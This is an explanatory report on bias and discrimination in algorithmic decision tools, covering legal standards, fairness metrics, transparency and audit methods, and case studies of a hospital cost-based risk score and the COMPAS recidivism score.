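# Bias and discrimination in AI systems: transparency and independent audits as remedies

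## How AI systems come to discriminate, and what transparency and audits are meant to do

Banks, employers, courts, hospitals and welfare offices use software to score, rank, match and select people. The software estimates who will repay a loan, which applicants merit an interview or which families a social worker should visit. Most of these systems are statistical models. A developer gathers records of past cases, runs a program that finds patterns linking facts about each person to what later happened, and applies those patterns to new people. Engineers use the term "label" for the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as a default or an arrest.

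A model can predict well on average and still treat some groups worse than others. Here, bias means a systematic difference of this kind, whether or not anyone intended it. Two remedies come up in almost every debate about bias. Transparency means disclosing how a system works and what it does. Independent oversight means having the system examined by someone who answers to neither its maker nor the organisation using it.

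### When a gap counts as discrimination

Bias in this statistical sense is wider than discrimination in the legal sense. The law protects groups defined by traits such as race, sex, age or disability, and it recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating a person worse because of such a trait, as when a landlord sets a program to reject Black applicants. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. The US Supreme Court brought disparate impact into employment law in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disadvantaged Black applicants and employees more than others, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court ruled against the company even though the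 lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

A gap alone does not prove a violation. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, describe the three steps a court follows in American employment cases. The plaintiff first has to show, usually with statistics, that a practice screens out a protected group disproportionately. The employer may then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, another method that serves the employer's purpose about as well with a smaller gap. So a gap may be lawful because it arose by chance, because something other than the challenged practice produced it, or because the employer has a good reason for the practice and no better method available. For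 example, a fire service that tests whether recruits can carry a hose up a ladder will probably pass fewer women than men, and whether the test is lawful depends on whether the job requires that ability.

European law has a similar structure. Council Directive 2000/43/EC, which covers racial and ethnic origin, separates direct from indirect discrimination. These correspond closely to disparate treatment and disparate impact, although direct discrimination in the EU requires no intent, as *It's complicated* (2025) points out. An apparently neutral rule that puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Once claimants establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none.

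US law on disparate impact is in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, that disparate-impact liability is constitutional only as a way of uncovering probable intentional discrimination. On that reading, an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The office's main argument is that liability for gaps in outcomes between groups pushes employers to make decisions by race to close them. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court has for years treated the bans on intentional discrimination and disparate impact as enforceable side by side. They added that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Title VII still provides for disparate-impact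 claims.

### Measuring a gap

Suppose a lender wants to test a model that flags applicants as likely to default. For a trial period, the lender grants every loan, whether or not the model flags the applicant, so that it can later see who repaid. The invented figures below show what would have happened if the lender had refused everyone the model flagged.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
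| Defaulted | 40 | 80 |
| Repaid | 160 | 120 |
| Flagged, and defaulted | 30 | 45 |
| Flagged, but repaid | 20 | 30 |
| Not flagged (loan approved) | 150 | 125 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome. Here the outcome is default, and the base rate is 20% in group A and 40% in group B. The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision, which is 75% for A (150 out of 200) and 62.5% for B. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For B that is 62.5 / 75, or about 0.83.

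Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that four US federal agencies published in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, an impact ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of disparate impact (the guidelines use the term "adverse impact"). The rule concerns jobs, but a lender can also use it as a rough test. This model passes the test. With six more refusals in group B, the ratio would fall to 0.79 and the model would fail.

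Such a cutoff is crude. The model passes, yet if the two groups really had the same chance of approval, a difference as large as the one in the table would turn up less than once in a hundred trials. The cutoff can just as easily flag a gap that may be due to chance. Raghavan and Kim describe a firm that hires three of ten men and two of ten women. The impact ratio is 0.67, a clear failure, but with one more woman and one fewer man hired, men would be the disadvantaged group. The guidelines allow for both errors in the 2024 edition from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. A smaller gap may count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. Courts have generally declined to treat the rule as decisive either way.

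Two further measures are the false positive rate and precision. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags. Among those who repaid, the model flagged 20 of 160 in group A, or 12.5%, and 30 of 120 in group B, or 25%. Precision is the share of flagged people who do have the outcome, and here it is 60% in both groups. A flag is therefore equally reliable in both groups, but a borrower who would repay is twice as likely to lose the loan in group B as in group A. The long dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal courts, is about which of these two facts should determine whether a model is fair.

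### Eight routes by which bias enters

Suresh and Guttag (2019) argued in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that "biased data", a common explanation for such gaps, covers too many different faults to help anyone repair them. They imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts job candidates' suitability from human ratings and seldom rates women as suitable. He also adds more women to the data, but nothing changes, because the new records carry the same slanted ratings as the old.

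AI systems can discriminate because their training data is unrepresentative. A company that builds a voice-interview scorer from recordings made in one city will score applicants with other accents less reliably. Even a perfectly representative sample may include too few examples of a small group for the system to learn from, since a group that makes up 5% of the population supplies only 5% of the sample.

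AI systems can discriminate when they learn from past decisions as if those decisions were correct. If a law firm's partners promoted few mothers over twenty years, a model trained on those promotions will rate mothers as poor prospects. It will still score well in testing, because the test measures only how well it predicts what the partners did.

A label can also be badly chosen even when every record is correct. An organisation often cares about something it cannot observe, such as academic success, and instead predicts something it can observe, such as graduation. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) call the resulting error a proxy-construct mismatch in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. A retailer that wants good sales staff and predicts first-year sales will underrate whichever group it used to post to its poorest districts. In a well-documented case from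 criminal justice, tools for estimating who will reoffend in fact predict who will be rearrested. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) found that unequal arrest rates affected every tool it investigated, and that Black people were disproportionately affected.

Rearrest is a proxy for crime, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Inputs can be proxies too, and may stand in for the protected trait itself. If ethnic groups live in different areas, an insurer that sets prices by postcode will charge them differently even if it never asks about ethnicity.

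An AI system can discriminate because of the goal it is given, even when its data and labels are sound. For example, a bank's telephone system might answer callers in order of expected profit, leaving pensioners with small savings to wait longest. This happens because expected profit correlates with age, even though nobody chose age as a criterion and the profit estimates may be exactly right.

Many organisations see outcomes only for the people they selected. A lender that turned away nearly all recent immigrants has almost no record of how immigrants repay, so its model has to extrapolate from other borrowers. The direction of the resulting bias is hard to predict from the history alone. It can run against the excluded group, but *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that it can also run in the group's favour. If a hiring manager demands more of Black applicants than of white ones, the few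 Black applicants who are hired will be unusually strong in ways that their files do not record. A model trained on the productivity of the people hired will then predict higher productivity for Black applicants in general, and favour them.

After deployment, an AI system's predictions can affect the data used for its later predictions. Suppose a city sends food inspectors to the streets where its model predicts violations, and many of the restaurants there belong to immigrants. The inspectors find violations on those streets because they look there. The model then uses the new records to predict violations on the same streets, and the city sends inspectors back the next year.

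Lastly, discrimination can arise when staff decide how to use a score. An adviser at a job centre may accept a low score for one client but overrule it for another whose life resembles her own, treating them unequally even if the scores are fair. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges given risk scores at sentencing systematically departed from the associated recommendations, and that the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Discretion can also reduce the harm a tool would cause. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that strictly following Virginia's risk assessment tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, and that judges avoided part of this increase by departing from it.

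A risk score can also reduce racial disparities in staff decisions. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared workers with and without a risk score. Among children with below-median risk, workers without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to open a case on a Black child than on another child of similar risk, and the score narrowed that gap. Black children were a small share of the sample, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result still suggests that testing a model on its own can miss how it affects people once staff use it.

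### Why deleting the protected trait does not work

A model can still discriminate after race and sex are removed from its data, an approach computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, because other data can act as proxies for them. Suppose two postcodes have 100 loan applicants each. In the northern one, 80 applicants belong to group A and 20 to group B; in the southern one, the numbers are reversed. A model that approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, even though it has no data on group membership. Deleting the postcode as well seldom helps much, because shopping habits, schools, first names and gaps in employment carry some of the same information, and a model can combine many weak clues.

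*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a test of how much a model's decisions still reflect the trait. For each decision, a standard technique calculates how much every input contributed to the result. A second model then predicts the person's group from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. This can happen even when selection rates are equal, because one input may help a group while another hurts it, and the two effects cancel out.

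Deleting data on group membership has drawbacks too. Suresh and Guttag note that men and women with similar underlying illnesses can develop different symptoms, so a medical model without data on sex may fit one sex badly. An organisation that keeps no record of group membership also cannot calculate any of the measures above. Some auditors work around this. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), for example, presents a method for cases where these data do not exist. The method is second-best, and can only show where closer examination might find indirect discrimination.

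### The argument for disclosure and outside examination

A woman rejected by a hiring program knows only her own result. To find out whether the program rejects women more often than men, she would need the results and sex of hundreds of other applicants. To compare false positive rates, she would also need to know which of them could have done the job. Because the pattern appears only in aggregate data, which no single applicant has, a person can be harmed by it for years without knowing they have reason to complain.

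The employer and the software maker have the aggregate data, or could assemble it. European law shifts the burden of proof to the defendant only after the claimant has produced facts that suggest discrimination, but the defendant holds most of those facts. American regulators long had a partial view because a 1966 rule required companies to report the race and sex of their workers, and the EEOC searched the reports for signs of discrimination. Hsu (2026) reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* that in December 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to end the collection.

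Employers hold the evidence of discrimination but have reasons not to examine it. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer that finds a disparate impact has to prove the selection method valid, which is technically demanding and expensive. Raghavan and Kim observe that this gives employers strong incentives to avoid scrutiny. The Office of Legal Counsel, which thinks the requirement unlawful, counted between 19 and 34 essential items of documentation, depending on the type of study. A firm that measures a gap and doesn't correct it also creates evidence for a future plaintiff. To discourage employers from avoiding the evidence, the guidelines allow agencies to infer disparate impact when an employer has kept no data and a group is underrepresented in the job. It is unclear how long that provision will last. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final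 rule in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines.

Transparency gives people evidence they could not otherwise get. Independent auditors have no product to protect and can do the statistical work that a rejected applicant cannot. Each remedy is weak without the other, because auditors with no information have little to test, and published information achieves nothing until someone competent reads it.

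Statistical audits face two serious objections. Raghavan and Kim warn that developers who know which statistic an inspector will check can tune a model to pass, which makes the statistic a poorer guide to everything it does not measure. This is a reason to use several measures and keep some of them unannounced. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to measurement itself, holding that merely requiring employers to measure gaps injects race into nearly every employment practice. Those who accept this view will see an audit for disparate impact as part of the harm. But they still need some way to detect intentional discrimination, and the Office accepts statistics as one kind of evidence for it.

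### Kinds of transparency

Disclosures described as "transparency" differ greatly in what they let a reader find out. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes transparency from explainability and auditability. Transparency means that information about a system's design, data and use is available. Explainability means that people can understand how the system works. Auditability means that the system can be evaluated systematically and independently, which depends on things like logs and traceable data. The table sets out the common forms of disclosure.

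| Form | What a reader can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the person | That software took part in the decision, and so that there is something to contest | How it works, and how others fared |
| Explanation of a decision | Whether the facts about one person are right, and which of them counted | Any pattern across a group |
| Documentation | The label, the sources of data, the tests the maker reports | Whether the account is true and complete |
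| Public register | Which systems an authority uses, and for what | How well any of them works |
| Published results | The size of a gap, for the chosen groups and measure | Other groups, other measures, the underlying data |
| Release of code | The procedure and any explicit rule, such as points deducted for a trait | What the model learned from its data, and how staff use it |

For a simple points system, releasing the code may be the most complete disclosure, because anyone can read a hand-written rule that subtracts ten points for foreign birth. In a model that learns from data, the code mostly describes the learning procedure, and the same procedure can produce a fair model from one set of records and an unfair one from another. The smile detector's engineer, for example, removed much of the gap by adding pictures, without needing to change the code. Publishing the learned numerical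 values as well helps, but a reader cannot work out a selection rate by looking at a million of them. Measuring that rate requires running the model on a realistic set of people whose group membership is known, and checking for false positives also requires knowing their outcomes. Group membership and outcomes are both records about individuals, which organisations often have good privacy reasons to withhold.

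### Kinds of audit, and how one proceeds

An audit is a structured examination of a system against standards set in advance. It is independent if the people who carry it out neither built the system nor use it. Internal audits are not independent, because a company's own staff carry them out, but those staff have the best access to the system and can catch a fault before release. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders put little trust in internal audits, partly because companies rarely share the results.

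In a commissioned audit, the maker or user of a system hires an outside firm, sometimes because a law requires it. The auditor has a contract and the client's cooperation, but the client usually pays and may also influence the scope and decide what to publish, so these audits vary in how independent they are. Journalists, academics and campaign groups carry out uninvited audits without the company's agreement, as the news organisation ProPublica did with COMPAS. Uninvited auditors choose their own questions and publish what they like, but they can use only the data they manage to obtain.

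Audits also differ in how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, an auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. This is enough for a paired test, in which the auditor submits two applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a first name, and compares the results. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the code and the model's internal values, and so has a better chance of finding which input causes a gap in results or whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. How much access an auditor needs is disputed, especially in lending.

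Most audits go through the same seven steps, and the lender from the table can serve as the example.

1. Scope. The auditor settles which version of the model to examine and at what point in the process. Auditing the score alone would miss loan officers who override it.
2. Groups. Comparing men with women is easy; comparing older Black women with everyone else may leave a few dozen people. Ferrara shows that ordinary measures often raise false alarms in such small groups and miss real gaps in large ones.
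3. Data. The auditor needs decisions, group membership and, for error rates, outcomes. Without the trial period in which the lender approved everyone, nobody would know which of the refused applicants would have repaid.
4. Measure. Impact ratio, false positive rate and precision gave three different impressions of one model, so an auditor who picks the measure after seeing the numbers can reach almost any verdict.
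5. Comparison. The auditor asks whether the gap exceeds what chance would produce and whether legitimate differences explain it. Ferrara's method for rankings tests whether group membership still matters between people who are alike in every feature relevant to the task. An auditor who finds that it does can go on to look for an alternative model with a smaller gap.
6. Report. A useful report gives the counts behind the ratios, so that others can recalculate them, and names the groups that were too small to assess.
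7. Follow-up. Somebody has to change the model, test it again and, where people have lost loans or jobs unfairly, put that right. Auditors seldom have the power to order any of this. Verma and colleagues add that when an audit comes only after deployment, repairs can take a long time, and the harm may go on spreading until they are finished.

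## A hospital risk score that used cost as a measure of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run care programmes for patients with several serious illnesses. The programmes pay for dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments to coordinate patients' treatment before they need emergency care. Places are expensive, and health systems have relied on commercial risk scores to decide who gets them. By industry estimates from the late 2010s, such scores covered roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used scores and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, although the model did not use race.

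### Cost in place of illness

Ideally, a hospital would offer places to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict because it depends on how each patient would fare with and without the programme. To simplify the problem, health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the score's maker used medical spending as a measure of need. The model used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, to predict its label, the patient's total medical costs in the following year.

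Carol, who is white, and Denise, who is Black, are invented patients. Both are 58 and have diabetes, high blood pressure and failing kidneys. Carol has a salaried job and lives near the hospital. She sees a kidney specialist every three months, and her care costs $14,000 a year. Denise loses pay when she takes an afternoon off, the clinic is two bus rides away, and a doctor there once dismissed her pain. She goes only when she has to, and her care costs $9,000 a year. In the model's training data, patients with claims like Denise's tended to have lower costs later than patients with claims like Carol's, so Carol scores high enough for automatic enrolment and Denise does not. Both scores may be exactly right as forecasts of spending, but Denise would have to become sicker than Carol to get the same score.

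Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than care for white patients. When the researchers compared people with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers did not establish why, but they point to poverty, which makes it harder to travel or take time off work, and to discrimination and mistrust between patients and doctors. They cite an experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with Black doctors accepted more of the preventive care they were offered.

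### Comparing health at equal scores

The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and used its records for 2013 to 2015, which covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. For each patient they had the scores, the claims data used to calculate them, later bills, and medical records with diagnoses and laboratory results. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th percentile, it asked their primary-care doctor to consider enrolling them.

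The main test was for calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same average outcome in each group. If R is the score and Y the outcome, a calibrated score satisfies

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

where E stands for the average. The result depends on what Y is. With the following year's costs as Y, the two sides were roughly equal. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. With health as Y, the equation failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. Judging by earlier research on diabetes, the difference in blood sugar alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

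To estimate how this affected enrolment, the researchers simulated a score without the health gap by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. The figure is idealised because the simulation used health data from the year the score was meant to predict. The replacement models the researchers later built raised the Black share by less.

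Several standard checks would have missed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the enrolment threshold, so they were selected at a higher rate than white patients, and the four-fifths rule would not have flagged a disadvantage. But they were also sicker, averaging 1.9 chronic conditions to white patients' 1.2, and a score that measured illness properly would have selected even more of them. A paired test that changed only the patient's race would have found nothing, because race was not an input. Comparing predicted with actual costs would have suggested that the score was fair. An auditor had to compare the scores with patients' health to find the bias.

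### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data. All three used the same training method and excluded race, and only the label differed. One predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

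| Label | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The health model was worse at finding patients with high total costs, but almost as good at finding those with high avoidable costs. The best argument for predicting total costs is that care programmes exist partly to save money, and the researchers accept that this made it a reasonable choice. But the programmes work mainly by preventing crises that lead to expensive emergency treatment, and they often increase spending on primary care. For that purpose,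 the health model looks like what American employment law calls a less discriminatory alternative.

Doctors did little to correct the bias when they decided whom to enrol. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and the difference may be due to chance. If the hospital had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score, 26.9% would have been Black.

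After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which the paper does not name. The company repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. As a first fix, the researchers and the company kept the inputs and training method but changed the label to an index that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The fix was tested only on existing data. The researchers continued to work with the company, unpaid, hoping to include an improved label in a later version of the product.

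Tools that predict rearrest instead of crime have the same fault, but changing what a tool predicts is a simple repair only if a better record exists. Hospitals had one because they already recorded diagnoses and test results for other reasons.

### Why this audit could find the cause

Obermeyer and colleagues knew what the model predicted and had its inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health and costs. So they could show that it predicted costs accurately for both Black and white patients, that Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients, and that using a different label reduced the bias. They could not have shown this with black-box access alone.

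Outside researchers rarely get this access, because companies treat their models as proprietary and medical records are confidential. These researchers got it through a hospital that used the score. Three of the four held posts at Boston hospitals, which may have helped. The team had no contact with the manufacturer until the analysis was complete, took no money from it, and signed no confidentiality agreement restricting what they could publish. They released their code and an artificial dataset that resembled the original, but privacy rules prevented them from releasing the patients' records, which limited how far others could check their work.

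Disclosing the label would probably not have been enough. In 2016, three years before the *Science* paper appeared, the Society of Actuaries published a comparison of ten widely used scores, including this one, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Specialists could therefore see that the industry treated cost as the target, but measuring the harm took a team with both the scores and the medical records.

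### Later research

Later studies have used the case to examine related problems. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) analyzes how the choice of inputs matters when the label is flawed. Adding an input can then make the score worse, though developers usually assume that more information improves a model. The distance to the nearest specialist, for example, might improve predictions of spending but make the score a worse guide to illness.

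*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested whether a small sample is enough to reveal a biased label. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels, using 1,024 patient records balanced by race. It reported that its method, AEquity, could identify the least biased label from this sample. A developer could use such a test before training a full model.

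Few researchers seem to make such checks routinely. Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025), in *Machine Learning and Public Health*, reviewed 35 Dutch studies published since 2021 and found that most did not analyse results by subgroup. These papers concern methods and research practice, so a hospital still needs to compare its current score with its own patients' health to find out whether the score has the same fault.

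### US rules on decision tools in health care

In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Section 1557 prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. According to the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, the rule bars hospitals and other covered organisations from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure a protected trait, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. According to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), the ban took effect in July 2024 and the other duties in May 2025.

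The duty to look for risky tools depends on their inputs, but the cost score's bias came from its label. One of the civil rights office's examples is an equation for estimating kidney function that gives different results for patients marked "Black" and "non-Black". The equation has led to fewer referrals of Black patients to kidney specialists. A hospital can find this problem by reading the list of inputs and fix it by switching to a version that omits race. The office also suggests testing whether a tool's output changes when its input for a protected trait changes. The cost score would have passed this test for race because race was not one of its inputs.

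The law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted that the rule does not directly address implicit bias. The cost score would probably still have triggered the duty, but only because it used age and sex. A hospital would be more likely to find the racial gap if it followed another of the office's suggestions and read published research on its tools.

The tool provisions were still in force in 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only where they expanded the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the other provisions remained in force.

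HHS may have made a more important change in July 2026, when it removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. The department argued that Title VI bans only intentional discrimination, and it shared the Office of Legal Counsel's worry about racial balancing. It will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intent. LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, points out that the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 uses Title VI's enforcement mechanisms, and it is unclear how readily HHS would now act against a tool with an unintended racial gap. The worry about racial balancing does not fit the cost score well, because although researchers needed data on race to measure the gap, the repaired model did not use race and predicted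 illness more directly.

The federal government is also withdrawing a disclosure requirement. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), makers of certified health-record software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool they offer since January 2025, including its intended use, training data, known risks and performance. MLO, a trade magazine for medical laboratories, reported that certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

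The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification scheme, proposed to end these "model cards" in December 2025. It cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to the law firm Reed Smith. ONC's final rule, issued in October 2026, removed 14 of the scheme's 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). But the rule still eliminated the model cards (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The changes take effect around the end of the year (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

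Hospitals can still ask for the same information when they buy software, and the Section 1557 rule gives them a reason to. But a small hospital may have little power to insist. When the civil rights office judges whether a hospital made reasonable efforts, it may consider what the developer told the hospital about the product. If a developer provides less information, the hospital will have more trouble detecting a biased tool, and it will also have a better excuse for missing it.

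## COMPAS and the dispute over what counts as a fair risk score

American courts, jails and probation services use risk scores to estimate who will commit another crime. One of the most widely used is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, now called Equivant. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, and Northpointe denied it. Both sides supported their claims with figures that did not contradict each other.

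### What COMPAS measures and who uses it

A COMPAS assessment draws on 137 questions, which staff answer from criminal records or put to the defendant. The questions cover past arrests, work, schooling, drug use and family. One is about how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The software combines some of the answers into risk scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. It produces separate scores for crime in general and for violent crime. Another part of the assessment identifies needs, such as housing or drug treatment.

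Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS in 2012 to help its officers supervise offenders, and judges there also began to see the scores at sentencing. Some jails use it to set inmates' security levels. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) reports that hundreds of jurisdictions use it.

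### ProPublica's audit

Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) explained the method in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, including 11,757 assessed before trial. The reporters downloaded about 80,000 public criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% were matched incorrectly.

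ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations. It chose two years because Northpointe's guide used that period. For the main comparison, it included the 7,214 people with enough follow-up and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
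| New arrest within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged, with a new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, without a new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. The ratio was larger for high scores alone, which 16% of Black defendants and 5% of white defendants in this group received. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, 48% of white defendants had a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

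ProPublica published its data and code, so others could check its work. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had applied the two-year cutoff to people without a new arrest but not to people with one, which left too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45% to 36%. It also lowers precision but barely changes the false positive rates behind ProPublica's accusation.

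### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe looked only at defendants whom COMPAS had flagged and compared the shares of Black and white defendants who were arrested again. In ProPublica's own table, these shares are close, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed that a given score meant about the same risk of rearrest for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also rejected ProPublica's conclusion, arguing that it rested on faulty statistics.

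Calibrating scores in this way is desirable because if a 7 meant a higher risk for one race than for another, a judge would have an incentive to consider race when reading it.

COMPAS did worse on this standard when ProPublica compared men and women. About 61% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of women with the same rating. A judge who read the rating the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

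### Why both claims can be true

The conflict follows from arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them will have a new arrest and (1 − p)N will not. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of future arrestees whom the score flags, which makes the number of correct flags pN × TPR. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

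FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × TPR

Chouldechova used this identity to explain the COMPAS dispute. If precision and TPR are the same in two groups but p differs, the false positive rates have to differ. The invented groups below both have a precision and TPR of 0.6.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Future arrestees | 500 | 200 |
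| Correct flags | 300 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 80 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

More people in Group A are later arrested, so the score produces more flags there, including more wrong ones. Group A also has fewer people who are not later arrested, so the share of them wrongly flagged is four times as high as in the other group.

In Broward County, the difference in base rates explains much, but not all, of the gap in false positive rates. If COMPAS had had the same precision and true positive rate for Black defendants as for white defendants, Black defendants' higher base rate alone would have produced a false positive rate of 38%. The actual rate was 45%, because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were later rearrested than of the white defendants who were.

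Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores with many levels in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, people who are later arrested have the same average score in both groups, and people who are not later arrested also have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every case perfectly. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those exceptions nearly holds. Even when base rates are equal, a score may fail to meet the conditions. The proof applies to any way of assigning risk, including a judge's own estimates.

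A court therefore has to decide which inequality to accept. Chouldechova calculated that if precision stayed equal and Black defendants' false positive rate were lowered to the white level, the score would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who are later rearrested, up from 28%. She thinks it may be better in some cases to let precision differ, for example by using a different cutoff for each race. Even a small difference in precision leaves much more room to balance the error rates. But such cutoffs are hard to reconcile with a ban on disparate treatment.

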